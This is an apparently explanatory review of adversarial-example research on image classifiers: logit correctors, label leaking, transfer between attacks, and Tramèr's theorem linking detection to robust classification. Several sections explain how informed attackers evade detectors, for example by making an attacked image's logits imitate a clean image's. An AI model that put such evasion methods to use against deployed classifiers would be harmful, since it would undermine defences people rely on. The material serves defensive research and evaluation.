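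This is fair when the network classified the clean image correctly, because y is then the label the network originally gave, and any untargeted attacker would have to lower its logit. It is a problem for images that the network had already misclassified. In the three-class example, suppose the clean logits are 2, 1 and −3, so the network answers A, but the true label is B. An attack away from B might produce logits of 8, −5 and −3, while an equally strong attack away from A would give −4, 7 and −3. A corrector that picks the lowest logit would answer B in the first case and A in the second. It would beat the network's clean answer in the first case only because the attack had used the true label.

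In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) named a closely related effect *label leaking*. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet images attacked with FGSM, using the true labels to compute the attacks. The network then scored 76.6% on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% on attacked ones. They argue that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, which the network learns to recognise.

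They define a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. When they trained a network on attacks computed from the predicted label, its accuracy on FGSM images with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 was 40.9%, compared with 85.3% after training with true labels. Not all of that difference is leakage, since training on attacks towards the least likely class gave 76.2%.

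Li and colleagues noticed the resemblance but had two reasons to treat their result as new. First, according to Kurakin and colleagues, leaking disappears with iterative attacks, and PGD is iterative and starts from a random point. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) likewise reports that leaking occurs in adversarial training with FGSM but not with PGD. Second, Li and colleagues point out that their corrector receives only the logits, not the altered image.

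Neither reason rules out a leak here. In adversarial training, the attack follows the gradients of the same network that might learn to read the label, so if the first step leaves a trace of the label, later steps can remove it. Li and colleagues' PGD follows only the gradients of the fixed classifier, and its objective doesn't depend on the corrector, so more steps would keep lowering the label's logit. Limiting the corrector's input to logits doesn't prevent a leak either, because the loss acts directly on the logits and the trace should be clearest there.

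### Which label the attack used

All of this assumes that Li and colleagues gave PGD the true label, which is unclear from their paper. They write the attack's loss in terms of y, but use y for both an image's label and the network's output. The CleverHans versions of PGD, MIM and C&W use the network's own prediction unless the user supplies a label. According to the documentation for the related one-step attack, this default is meant to avoid label leaking.

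If Li and colleagues kept the default, the attack would have depended only on the clean image and the network, so it could not have added any information about the true label. An accuracy of 88.29% would then mean that classifying an image from DenseNet-121's response to the attacked version is much more accurate than using its prediction on the clean image. That is not impossible, but a far simpler explanation is that the attack used true labels.

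The leak would not affect the results on the 1,000 selected images. ResNet-50 classified all of them correctly, so their predicted and true labels are the same, and attacking away from either label is the same attack. These are also the images that matter in practice, because an attacker has little reason to attack an image that the network already misclassifies. The 75.4% recovery rate is therefore a better measure of the corrector than the 72.39% overall accuracy. The equivalent rate for DenseNet-121 is 90.5%, which is still very good.

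### Experiments that would settle it

The simplest test is to attack the validation images again using the network's predicted labels, then run the existing correctors on the results. If leaking explains the extra accuracy, corrected accuracy should fall to around 57% for ResNet-50 and 67% for DenseNet-121, about what the correctors would reach by recovering only the networks' correct answers. If it stays near 72% and 88%, the explanation is wrong.

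The results should separate images that the network originally classified correctly from those it did not. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues make a similar distinction when they measure how often a defender can retrieve the network's original prediction and how often the true class. Overall accuracy could mislead, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that networks trained on one-step attacks can do better on attacked images than on clean ones, even when the attack never receives the true labels. Training had changed those networks, whereas Li and colleagues kept their classifiers fixed, so the same effect need not occur here.

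A more direct test would give the attack a random wrong label to move away from and check whether the corrector outputs that label. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a similar experiment on networks trained with one-step attacks. After these networks had overfitted to the attack, they often predicted the random label used to compute it, in some cases more than 90% of the time. If the logit corrector did the same, it would be recovering the label from the attack rather than classifying the image.

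Li and colleagues evaluated the learned corrector only on untargeted attacks, so their results do not show whether it would work better than the previous section's lookup table against attacks aimed at randomly chosen target classes. The lookup table was almost useless against those attacks. An untargeted attack keeps pushing the original class's logit down even after the label has changed, because p_y − 1 approaches −1 as p_y shrinks. A targeted attack that maximises the target's probability pushes each other logit down in proportion to that class's current probability, so it hardly acts on the original class's logit once that class has become improbable. The mark on the original class should therefore be much fainter.

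## Whether a correction learned on one attack works on another

In the previous section, each corrector was tested on the attack that produced its training data. Defenders rarely know which attack is coming, so Li and colleagues also tested each of their four ResNet-50 correctors on the other three attacks. Some worked almost as well on an unfamiliar attack as on the one they were trained on, while others recovered nothing.

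### Four correctors against four attacks

The table gives the share of the same 1,000 test images whose correct label each corrector recovered.

| Corrector trained on | PGD images | MIM images | DeepFool images | C&W images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| C&W | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

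The PGD and MIM correctors are nearly interchangeable, which makes sense because both attacks maximise the same loss under the same kind of limit. The PGD corrector does better on MIM images than on PGD images because MIM images are easier to correct. A fairer measure of transfer compares the PGD corrector with the corrector trained on each attack. The PGD corrector recovers 98% as many MIM images as the MIM corrector, 72% as many DeepFool images as the DeepFool corrector, and 15% as many C&W images as the C&W corrector.

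Transfer can also work in only one direction. The C&W corrector recovers 73.5% of DeepFool images, about as many as the DeepFool corrector does, but the DeepFool corrector recovers only 19.2% of C&W images. Li and colleagues suggest that DeepFool leaves simpler patterns, so a corrector that has learned C&W's patterns can handle DeepFool's as well. The C&W corrector may also change labels more readily, since it mislabelled far more clean images than the DeepFool corrector did.

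If all four attacks were equally likely, the PGD corrector would be the best single choice, with an average recovery rate of 56.5%. Using the matching corrector for each attack would raise the average to 76.5%. An attacker who can choose the attack does much more damage, because every corrector recovers at most about 10% of images from at least one attack. The attacker can find that attack in a few attempts with standard software, without knowing how the corrector works.

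### Why the DeepFool corrector fails on PGD

After a DeepFool attack, the original class usually has the second-highest logit, just below the top one. A corrector trained on DeepFool examples can therefore learn to switch to the second class when the top two logits are nearly equal, and to keep the network's prediction when the gap is large. PGD usually produces a large gap, so this corrector would keep the wrong labels.

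The results fit this explanation. The DeepFool corrector was right on 0.0% of PGD images and 0.1% of MIM images, the same as the network without a corrector. Li and colleagues did not report which labels the corrector gave, so we cannot confirm that it left the network's labels unchanged.

The PGD corrector recovers 54.5% of DeepFool images. If it had learned only to reject winners with a wide lead, it would accept DeepFool's narrow winners and leave those images uncorrected, so it must rely on something besides the size of the lead.

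### Looking inside the corrector

To find out which input logits a corrector relies on, Li and colleagues calculated the derivative

H_{i,k}(z) = ∂g(z)_i / ∂z_k,

where z is the list of logits and g(z) the corrected list. It measures how fast the corrected logit of class i rises as the input logit of class k rises. In a corrector with one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum over the hidden units that are active for that image. Each unit contributes its weight from input k multiplied by its weight to output i. Different images activate different units, so the same input logit can favour one class in one image and another class in the next.

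For an attacked image whose true class is i, they then scored each input class k by

S_k = H_{i,k}(z) − (1/C) Σ_l H_{l,k}(z),

where C = 1,000 is the number of classes. For example, if raising an input logit by 1 raises the right answer's corrected logit by 0.5 and lowers the average corrected logit by 0.2, then S_k is 0.7. They recorded the ten highest-scoring classes for each of the 1,000 test images. The ten classes that appeared most often are the attack's *supporting classes*.

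For PGD, the supporting classes mostly do not depend on what the image shows, as they would if other breeds of dog helped to recover a dog. Across all 50,000 validation images, the logit that did most to raise the right answer usually belonged to one of the same six classes. The logit that did most to lower the average was usually the one for "manhole cover", on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 as well as ResNet-50. In the images that Li and colleagues examined individually, "manhole cover" was always among the three highest-scoring classes.

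The corrector may use these logits to detect an attack. A high "manhole cover" logit would be a sign that the winning class is wrong, and the rest of the list would determine which class to choose instead. This could also explain how the PGD corrector recovers DeepFool images, since "manhole cover" is the most frequent supporting class for DeepFool too.

Li and colleagues tested how much the supporting classes matter by lowering their logits by 20 and running the corrector again. They report that correction then almost always failed, and that the corrector was very likely to give the same wrong label as the attacked network. This fits the idea that the corrector uses the supporting classes to detect an attack, because without that signal it should treat the image as clean and keep the network's label.

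The test does not establish that the corrector depends on the supporting classes in particular, because any equally large change to the logits might also break it. Lowering a logit by 20 divides that class's odds against any unchanged class by about 485 million, so the altered lists may have been unlike anything in the corrector's training data. Li and colleagues give no failure rate and did not try lowering ten other logits by the same amount.

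The supporting classes are also relevant to the second premise, that hand-written rules cannot make good use of the traces. If a few fixed logits signal a PGD attack, a person could write a rule that adds them up and flags high totals. But the derivatives show only how the corrector reacts to these logits, not whether attacks raise them. An easy first check would be to compare the "manhole cover" logit before and after an attack, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

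### Whether shared supporting classes predict transfer

Li and colleagues claim that the overlap between two attacks' supporting classes indicates how well correctors transfer between them. They measured overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, Σ_k √(p_k q_k), where p_k and q_k are presumably how often class k appears among each attack's supporting classes, expressed as shares that add up to 1. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they have no classes in common.

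They report the coefficient for four of the six pairs of attacks. The table sets it beside the recovery rates in both directions.

| Pair | Overlap | Trained on first, tested on second | Trained on second, tested on first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and MIM | 0.966 | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| DeepFool and C&W | 0.922 | 19.2% | 73.5% |
| PGD and DeepFool | 0.900 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD and C&W | 0.862 | 10.3% | 4.4% |

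If we average the two directions, recovery falls with overlap across the four pairs, from 78% to 46%, 27% and 7%. This supports the claim somewhat, but four pairs would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

Overlap does not predict how well a particular corrector will transfer. The coefficient is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why a corrector trained on C&W works on DeepFool but one trained on DeepFool mostly fails on C&W. A corrector trained on PGD also recovers almost three times as many images on DeepFool as one trained on DeepFool recovers on C&W, even though PGD and DeepFool have a lower overlap. The coefficients all lie between 0.86 and 0.97, while the recovery rates range from 0% to 86%.

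The way Li and colleagues count supporting classes may be part of the problem. For DeepFool, they found that the highest-scoring class was always the image's true class, by a wide margin. But the test set has one image per class, so each class ranks first for only one image in 1,000, which is unlikely to put it on the list of supporting classes. The overlap measure therefore reflects little of the difference they use to explain why the DeepFool corrector fails on PGD.

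The measure would have little practical use even if it were accurate, because finding an attack's supporting classes requires a corrector trained on that attack. A defender who has both correctors and the attacked logits can instead run one corrector on the other attack's logits and count the correct labels.

### Telling attacks apart

Other researchers have trained classifiers to identify the attack that produced an image, which gives independent evidence that attacks leave different traces. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 to classify images as clean or as the product of one of five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of C&W, and a patch attack that changes only a small square of the image.

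Given only the image, the network was right 57.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 59.4% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. When it was also given the attacker's exact change to the image, accuracy rose to 94.2% and 95.7%. A real defender does not have that change, so Souri and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked image. With this estimate, accuracy was 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

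*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on more than 180,000 ImageNet images altered by 13 attacks. The method identified the attack correctly 80.14% of the time, though several of the "attacks" were crude distortions, such as blurring or lower contrast, that were easy to recognise. Most of the confusion was among DeepFool, C&W and NewtonFool, which all make very small changes. Accuracy on FGSM rose with the size of its changes, from 74.9% at a limit of 2/255 to 94.5% at 16/255.

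These classifiers take pixels as input, so their results do not show that the traces remain distinct in the last layers. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues come closer to showing this in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*. They summarised the activations in a late layer of a CIFAR-10 network with 176 statistics, such as how many values were unusually high or low, and trained a small network to name the attack from them. Accuracy was 93.5% after they merged those of the 11 attacks that were too similar to separate into groups. The merging raised accuracy considerably, since they chose the groups based on which attacks the small network confused.

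DeepFool and the ℓ2 version of C&W were in the same group, and PGD was in another. This matches the corrector results, where C&W is closer to DeepFool than to PGD. However, PGD and BIM were also in different groups, although they are almost the same algorithm. A classifier can evidently detect small differences, perhaps including differences in settings, so two attacks that it can tell apart may not need different corrections.

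Souri and colleagues found a different grouping when they measured how strongly each attack affected the gradients of the network's weights, compared with clean images. PGD and ℓ2 C&W mostly affected the final layers, while DeepFool mostly affected the earlier ones. They ran C&W for 1,000 steps, whereas Li and colleagues stopped after 25 iterations, so the two studies may have used rather different C&W images.

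### Combining several corrections

Distinct traces make it hard for a corrector trained on one attack to handle another, but they could also let a defender identify the attack first and then choose a suitable corrector. Manohar-Alers and colleagues suggest designing defences for particular types of attack, though they did not build any.

Based on the cross-attack table, a classifier would need to separate only two groups of attacks. If it sent PGD and MIM images to the PGD corrector, and DeepFool and C&W images to the C&W corrector, without any mistakes, average recovery would be 75.4%, about one point below using all four correctors. Manohar-Alers and colleagues report almost perfect separation of PGD from C&W on CIFAR-10.

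Such a system would still have to keep clean images away from the C&W corrector, which mislabels many of them. It would also have trouble with attacks that were not in its training data. Ambati and colleagues held some attacks out of training and tested whether their classifier could identify just the broad family of each. The families were attacks that use gradients, attacks that use only the network's decisions, and attacks that apply one change to every image. The classifier was right 57.2% of the time.

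One corrector can also be trained on several attacks, which Li and colleagues did not try with logits. Results from Souri and colleagues suggest that this can work, at least for images. They trained their reconstruction network on all five attacks together and classified its reconstructions with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 90.9% under PGD, from 7.4% to 87.6% under DeepFool and from 0.1% to 88.2% under ℓ2 C&W, with no loss on clean images.

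The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where PGD accuracy rose from 0.3% to 37.8%, compared with 65.1% on clean images. The network had also seen every attack in training. These results therefore show that a single correction can help against attacks that leave different traces, but not that it would work on a new attack.

### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Detection seems to transfer better than correction. Roth et al.'s corrector lost accuracy on C&W, but Yang et al. and Fidel et al. found that their detectors remained accurate on attacks left out of training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on PGD performed strongly on C&W, AutoAttack and MIM.

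This is probably because a detector only has to identify an input as unusual, whereas a corrector has to find the original class's new position in the ranking. In the three-class example, a detector could flag both the lightly and the heavily attacked image, for different reasons, but no fixed position in the ranking gives the right label for both.

Not every detector transfers to new attacks, however. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on PGD and a single-step gradient attack against a ResNet-18. It was 97.5% accurate on C&W images, while a baseline labelled MD, probably Mahalanobis distance, was 71% accurate and caught 51% of the attacks. When the C&W images were made by attacking a different network, the new detector was still 95% accurate, but the baseline caught 17% of the attacks.

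### Moving a detector to another network

Replacing the classifier causes a further problem, because a feature-based detector depends on the features of one particular network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tried to move a detector to a new classifier without rebuilding all of it. The original detector works as follows:

1. Take the outputs of four stages of the classifier, average each over the image, and convert each into a vector of 128 numbers.
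2. Compare the four vectors and update each one using those most similar to it.
3. Feed the results and the similarities into a small network that estimates the probability of an attack.

For a new classifier, they keep the second and third steps fixed and learn a new conversion for the first. They also run the image through the old classifier and use its vectors to adjust the new ones. If v_t is a vector from the new classifier and v_s the matching one from the old, the detector uses

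v_t + 0.1 tanh(R(v_t, v_s)),

where R is a small learned network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three transfers between networks: from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, the reverse, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different design. They used three sets of small images and between 1% and 100% of the available training data. Informed attackers tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all these conditions.

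| Detector on the new classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without retraining | 29.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| Moved detector without the adjustment | 81.9% |
| Moved detector, adjusted without the old classifier's vectors | 81.9% |
| Full GraphRectify | 87.7% |

Without retraining, the old detector scores far below the 50% expected from guessing on a new classifier, perhaps partly because the attackers were trying to make their images look clean to it. For MobileNetV2, the first step also used random, untrained conversions wherever the old ones did not fit, so that part of the comparison is weak evidence of what the detector had learned.

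GraphRectify beat training from scratch by 3.7 points overall and by 6.9 points when transferring to MobileNetV2. But with only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. This limits GraphRectify's usefulness, because defenders with very little data for the new classifier have the most to gain from reusing an old detector.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reusing the old detector. Without the old classifier's vectors, the moved detector did worse than one trained from scratch. The full version may do better mainly because it uses two classifiers' responses to the same image, when the attack targeted only one of the classifiers. A fair comparison would train a detector from scratch on the vectors from both, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test this. Running the old classifier also adds computation to every check.

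Li and colleagues did not test whether a logit corrector can move between networks. This should be easier to try than moving a feature-based detector, because two ImageNet classifiers produce logits for the same 1,000 classes, so no conversion is needed. It is encouraging that "manhole cover" was important on all three of their networks. But PGD raised the mean logit on ImageNet while similar attacks lowered it on a digit network, so a corrector could learn a pattern that is reversed on another network. Running the ResNet-50 corrector on the attacked logits of DenseNet-121 would be an easy first test.

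## Attackers who know about the defence

Most of the attacks described so far were designed only to fool the classifier. The traces they left could be an unavoidable effect of fooling a network, or they could appear only because the attacks weren't designed to hide them.

Tests with informed attackers help separate the two explanations. If a trace is unavoidable, an attacker who tries to remove it should fail or need a much larger change to the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) has the attacker design the attack after the defence is complete, so the attacker only has to find a weakness in that particular defence.

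### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than believed even against the ordinary C&W attack, which was not designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each detector, they evaded all ten. Five detectors made the network no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

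One of the ten detectors relied on a trace that attacks clearly did not need to leave. Attacks on MNIST digits showed up strongly in statistical components that clean digits hardly use, because clean digits almost always have a black border and attacks tended to brighten it a little. Carlini and Wagner could evade the detector by avoiding those components while still fooling the network. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

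The kernel density detector, which flags images whose penultimate features lie in sparsely populated regions, failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the attacked image lay in a denser region than its original. Density scores are weak near class boundaries, which is where the C&W attack stops. On MNIST the detector caught the ordinary attack. An informed attack evaded it, but the average ℓ2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. An attack based on a separate 5% of the training images worked just as well, so the attacker did not need the defender's data.

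The hardest detector to evade was the dropout-based uncertainty score of Feinman and colleagues. It still detected 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They realised that the attack's objective was hard to optimise, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but it was still too small to see. The detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped after the first attempt, so a failed informed attack may only mean that the attack was poor.

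### The noise test under informed attack

Roth and colleagues tested their noise-based defence against an informed attacker. Since the defence adds noise to the image, they used a version of PGD that looks for changes that work well on average over 100 noisy copies. They also tried attacking the test statistic directly, but this worked less well. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attacks caught | False positives | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, corrected | Clean, corrected |
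|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 56.0% | 91.7% |
| Seven-layer network | 75.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 56.6% | 91.2% |
| Four-layer network | 81.3% | 4.1% | 14.5% | 56.5% | 69.0% |

The last three columns give the accuracy of the labels. On the WideResNet, corrected accuracy was 92.7% under the uninformed attack and 56.0% under the informed one. The adversarially trained WideResNet did about as well under PGD as the noise test did under the informed attack, but it labelled only 87.3% of clean images correctly. If no attacker could lower the 56.0% further, it would still be a good result, because the noise test would have matched adversarial training while losing less accuracy on clean images.

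Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did better in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including this one. They got past all thirteen and substantially reduced their accuracy, although almost all of the original papers had included some test with an attacker who knew about the defence. They contacted the developers of every defence, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

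Their analysis of the noise test explains why the original informed attack was too weak. The test measures how much of the winning class's lead over another class disappears when the defender adds noise. Suppose that on a clean picture of a cat, "cat" leads "dog" by 5, and noise reduces the lead to 4.5. There are two ways for an attacked image to lose much more than that 0.5:

- PGD produces an unusually large lead, perhaps 20, so there is a lot to lose.
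- C&W stops near the boundary with a lead close to 0, and noise can easily turn it into a deficit of 3.

Averaging PGD over noisy copies makes the wrong label survive noise, but does not stop its lead from becoming abnormally large. To pass the test, an attacked image needs a lead of ordinary size that withstands noise about as well as a clean image's does, and a misclassified image can have such a lead.

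Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered images so that their logits resembled those of a clean image from another class. They used the defence's own code and the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The test caught 17% of these attacked images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types combined. Once the attack also took the noise into account, the test caught 0%, which is below its false positive rate, and every attacked image still fooled the classifier.

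Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack and tested it on a ResNet-56. Attacked images were less likely to set off an alarm than clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the noise test caught at most 2.2% of the attacked images at any of four noise levels. The group's own trained detector, which had done better than the noise test against uninformed attackers, caught at most 1.6%.

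They also mapped the region around these images and did not find the cone that Roth and colleagues had found around attacked images. The images withstood noise nearly as well as clean ones. Therefore, only certain attacks produce the cone.

A less thorough attack, which accounted only for the noise, weakened the hand-written test much more than the trained detector. When Hosseini and colleagues ran this attack at a noise level of 13 brightness steps, the share caught by the hand-written test fell from 96.6% to 3.6% at a 1% false positive rate, while the trained detector still caught 74.9%. Learning from data thus helped the defender against an attacker who had adapted partly, but not against one who had adapted fully.

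### Retraining the detector

A defender might respond by training on the new attacks. Hosseini and colleagues tried this, and the retrained detector caught 62.7% of the imitations at a false positive rate of 5%. The imitations had evidently left a trace of their own. But the retrained detector caught only 1.7% when the attacker took it into account.

They then repeated the exchange for 25 rounds. In each round they attacked the current detector, then trained it further on 1,000 newly attacked images and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations, but only 2.9% of new attacks made against it.

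Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their evidence comes from only one network and one dataset. The detectors used only ten logits and the averages of those logits under noise. The detector was also small, so a larger one trained on more images might have resisted attack for longer.

The penultimate features contain information that the logits lack, so a failure of detection from logits does not prove that detection from features will fail too. However, Tramèr and colleagues report that imitating a clean image's features at an inner layer is an effective way to evade many detectors, and the kernel density result suggests the same. GraphRectify, described in the previous section, did much better against informed attackers, but that result comes from its developers' own attack, and the 2020 review shows that such results often fail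 to hold up.

Adversarially trained networks may be an exception. Earlier work found it hard to make such a network give an image the logits of a different class, so Tramèr and colleagues think imitation would probably fail against a noise test built on one. They leave open how well the test would work. It might have little to detect, since adversarial training also seems to remove much of the trace.

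### What this means for the logit corrector

Li and colleagues report no test of their corrector against an informed attacker. The defence cited as "Li et al. (2019)" in the 2020 review comes from a different paper, about generative classifiers. There are still good reasons to expect the corrector to fail against an informed attacker.

The corrector receives only the logits, so it must give the same answer to any two images with the same logits. It is also trained to keep the correct labels of clean images, because it would be unusable otherwise. On ResNet-50, the version trained on PGD kept the right label for 96.5% of the clean test images. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its logits match those of a typical clean picture of a cat, the corrector will therefore almost certainly answer "cat".

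The corrector is also a neural network, so together with the classifier it forms one longer network, on which gradient-based attacks work. Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in a defence that blurred the image before classifying it. Blurring amounts to adding a layer at the front of the network, and an attacker who treated it as one needed no larger change to the image than without the blur.

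The main doubt is whether the attack scales to ImageNet, where imitation is harder because there are 1,000 logits instead of ten. But the attacker can also adjust 150,528 pixel values instead of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and Li and colleagues allow changes twice as large as those in the experiments above. The imitation only has to be close enough for the corrector to keep the wrong label. Testing the attack on the ResNet-50 corrector would settle the question, and it would take little compute because both networks stay fixed.

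### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

These results show only that particular detectors failed, so a better one might still succeed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that applies to every detector.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is *robust* on a clean image x at distance ε if it gives x the right label and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Requiring the right label for x itself excludes detectors that reject everything. The theorem is that anyone with a detector that is robust on x at distance ε can build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label to every image within ε/2 of x.

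The classifier first runs the detector on the input x̂, which may have been attacked. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

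1. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find a different image x′ instead. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, the distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. The detector is robust at distance ε, so it must either reject x′ or label it correctly. It accepted x′, so the label is right.

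Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. Choosing the nearer valid message corrects the error only if a single bit was flipped.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. It may also reject clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean images can be lower than the classifier's.

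The theorem implies that a detector that works against every change within the limit would already contain the information needed to recover the right label for changes up to half that limit. Many researchers turned to detection because they thought it was easier than correction, and it does seem to be easier when attackers don't know about the defence.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers can presumably exist, and so can robust detectors.

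The classifier in the proof may also be far too slow to run. It has to search every image within a given distance, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that reliably when the detector is a deep network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist without giving anyone a practical robust classifier. Tramèr replies that researchers do not know how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so it appears to be limited by the amount of data, and the construction in the proof needs no extra data. A robust detector would therefore be surprising, but this argument does not prove that none exists.

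The definition of robustness is also strict. It counts a detector as failing on an image if a single nearby point would evade it, even if no attacker could find that point. A detector that fails by this definition could still be useful in practice if such points are rare or hard to find. It could also catch nearly every PGD attack, so the theorem does not contradict the high detection rates in earlier sections.

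Finally, the proof requires a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, as in step 3. The usual measure of adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, lacks this property, so the theorem does not apply to patches measured this way.

### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If the claim would imply a classifier far more robust than any that exists, either the detector is a breakthrough or the evaluation was too weak. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy as at least

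1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate).

The estimate is conservative because it can count the same image more than once. The table compares the CIFAR-10 figures for three detectors from earlier sections with the accuracy, at half the distance, of the best robust classifier available to him.

| Detector | Size limit | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
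|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues (density and dropout) | 2.7 (ℓ2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues (noise test) | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors were more than the best classifiers could match. Most of the papers had tested only uninformed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they held for the worst case. Lee and colleagues' measurements could therefore be correct despite the figure for their detector, but they are almost certainly a poor guide to what an informed attacker could do.

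The noise test was one of the two that passed this check. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took the defence into account, so their claim was modest enough to be believable, but the detection rate later fell to 0%. Passing the check is no evidence that a claim is true, though failing it is a reason for suspicion.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit can defeat them, and their results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and one such detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. At twice those limits, the figures were 33% and 32%. Detection does seem easier, but only by about the factor of two that the theorem allows.

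### Attackers with less access

Many real attackers may never study the defence, or may not have the network's weights, but the papers discussed here do not measure how common such attackers are. Even without studying the defence, an attacker can usually defeat the logit corrector trained on PGD by switching to an ordinary C&W attack.

Attackers who can only send queries are easier to defend against. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, again including the noise test, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their attackers could not see the weights. The stronger ones could see the defended system's output labels and had between 1% and 100% of its training data. They used these to train a substitute network, which they attacked instead. Even so, seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over having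 no defence.

Such an attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing how it works, because the labels used to train the substitute already reflect what the defence does. A defender who hides the weights may therefore still face an informed attacker. Mahmood and colleagues also warn that a defence can resist attackers who have the weights and still fail against those who do not. This can happen when a defence only makes gradients useless, because an attacker who relies on queries does not need the defended network's gradients.

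However, attacks are harder when the attacker has limited access to the network. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best attacks built on a substitute network typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that rely only on the predicted label can do as well as gradient-based ones only if they run until they stop improving, which can take many queries. A detector may therefore be worth having in a system that keeps its weights private and limits how often each user can query it.

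### Planting a trace on purpose

If attackers can avoid leaving a natural trace, a defender might plant one that is harder to avoid. In *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train a network with deliberate weaknesses called *trapdoors*. For each label they want to protect, they train the network to give that label to any image containing a chosen pattern. An attack that searches for a small change leading to that label should find this planted shortcut first, because it is easier to reach than the network's natural weaknesses.

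The defender knows what activations the trapdoor produces and flags any input that produces similar ones, by default comparing them in the layer just before softmax. The defender therefore decides in advance what the trace will look like, instead of following the usual method of collecting attacks and looking for what they share. Shan and colleagues report that trapdoors detected several standard attacks, including PGD and C&W, with high accuracy and little effect on normal classification.

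Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights but not its training data or the detector. If the detector leaks, the defender is supposed to replace it and the trapdoors. They tested several countermeasures an attacker might try, and the defence withstood them. But before publication they also worked with an outside collaborator on attacks aimed at the design's specific weaknesses, and they acknowledge that these attacks weakened the defence. They present only preliminary ideas for a remedy.

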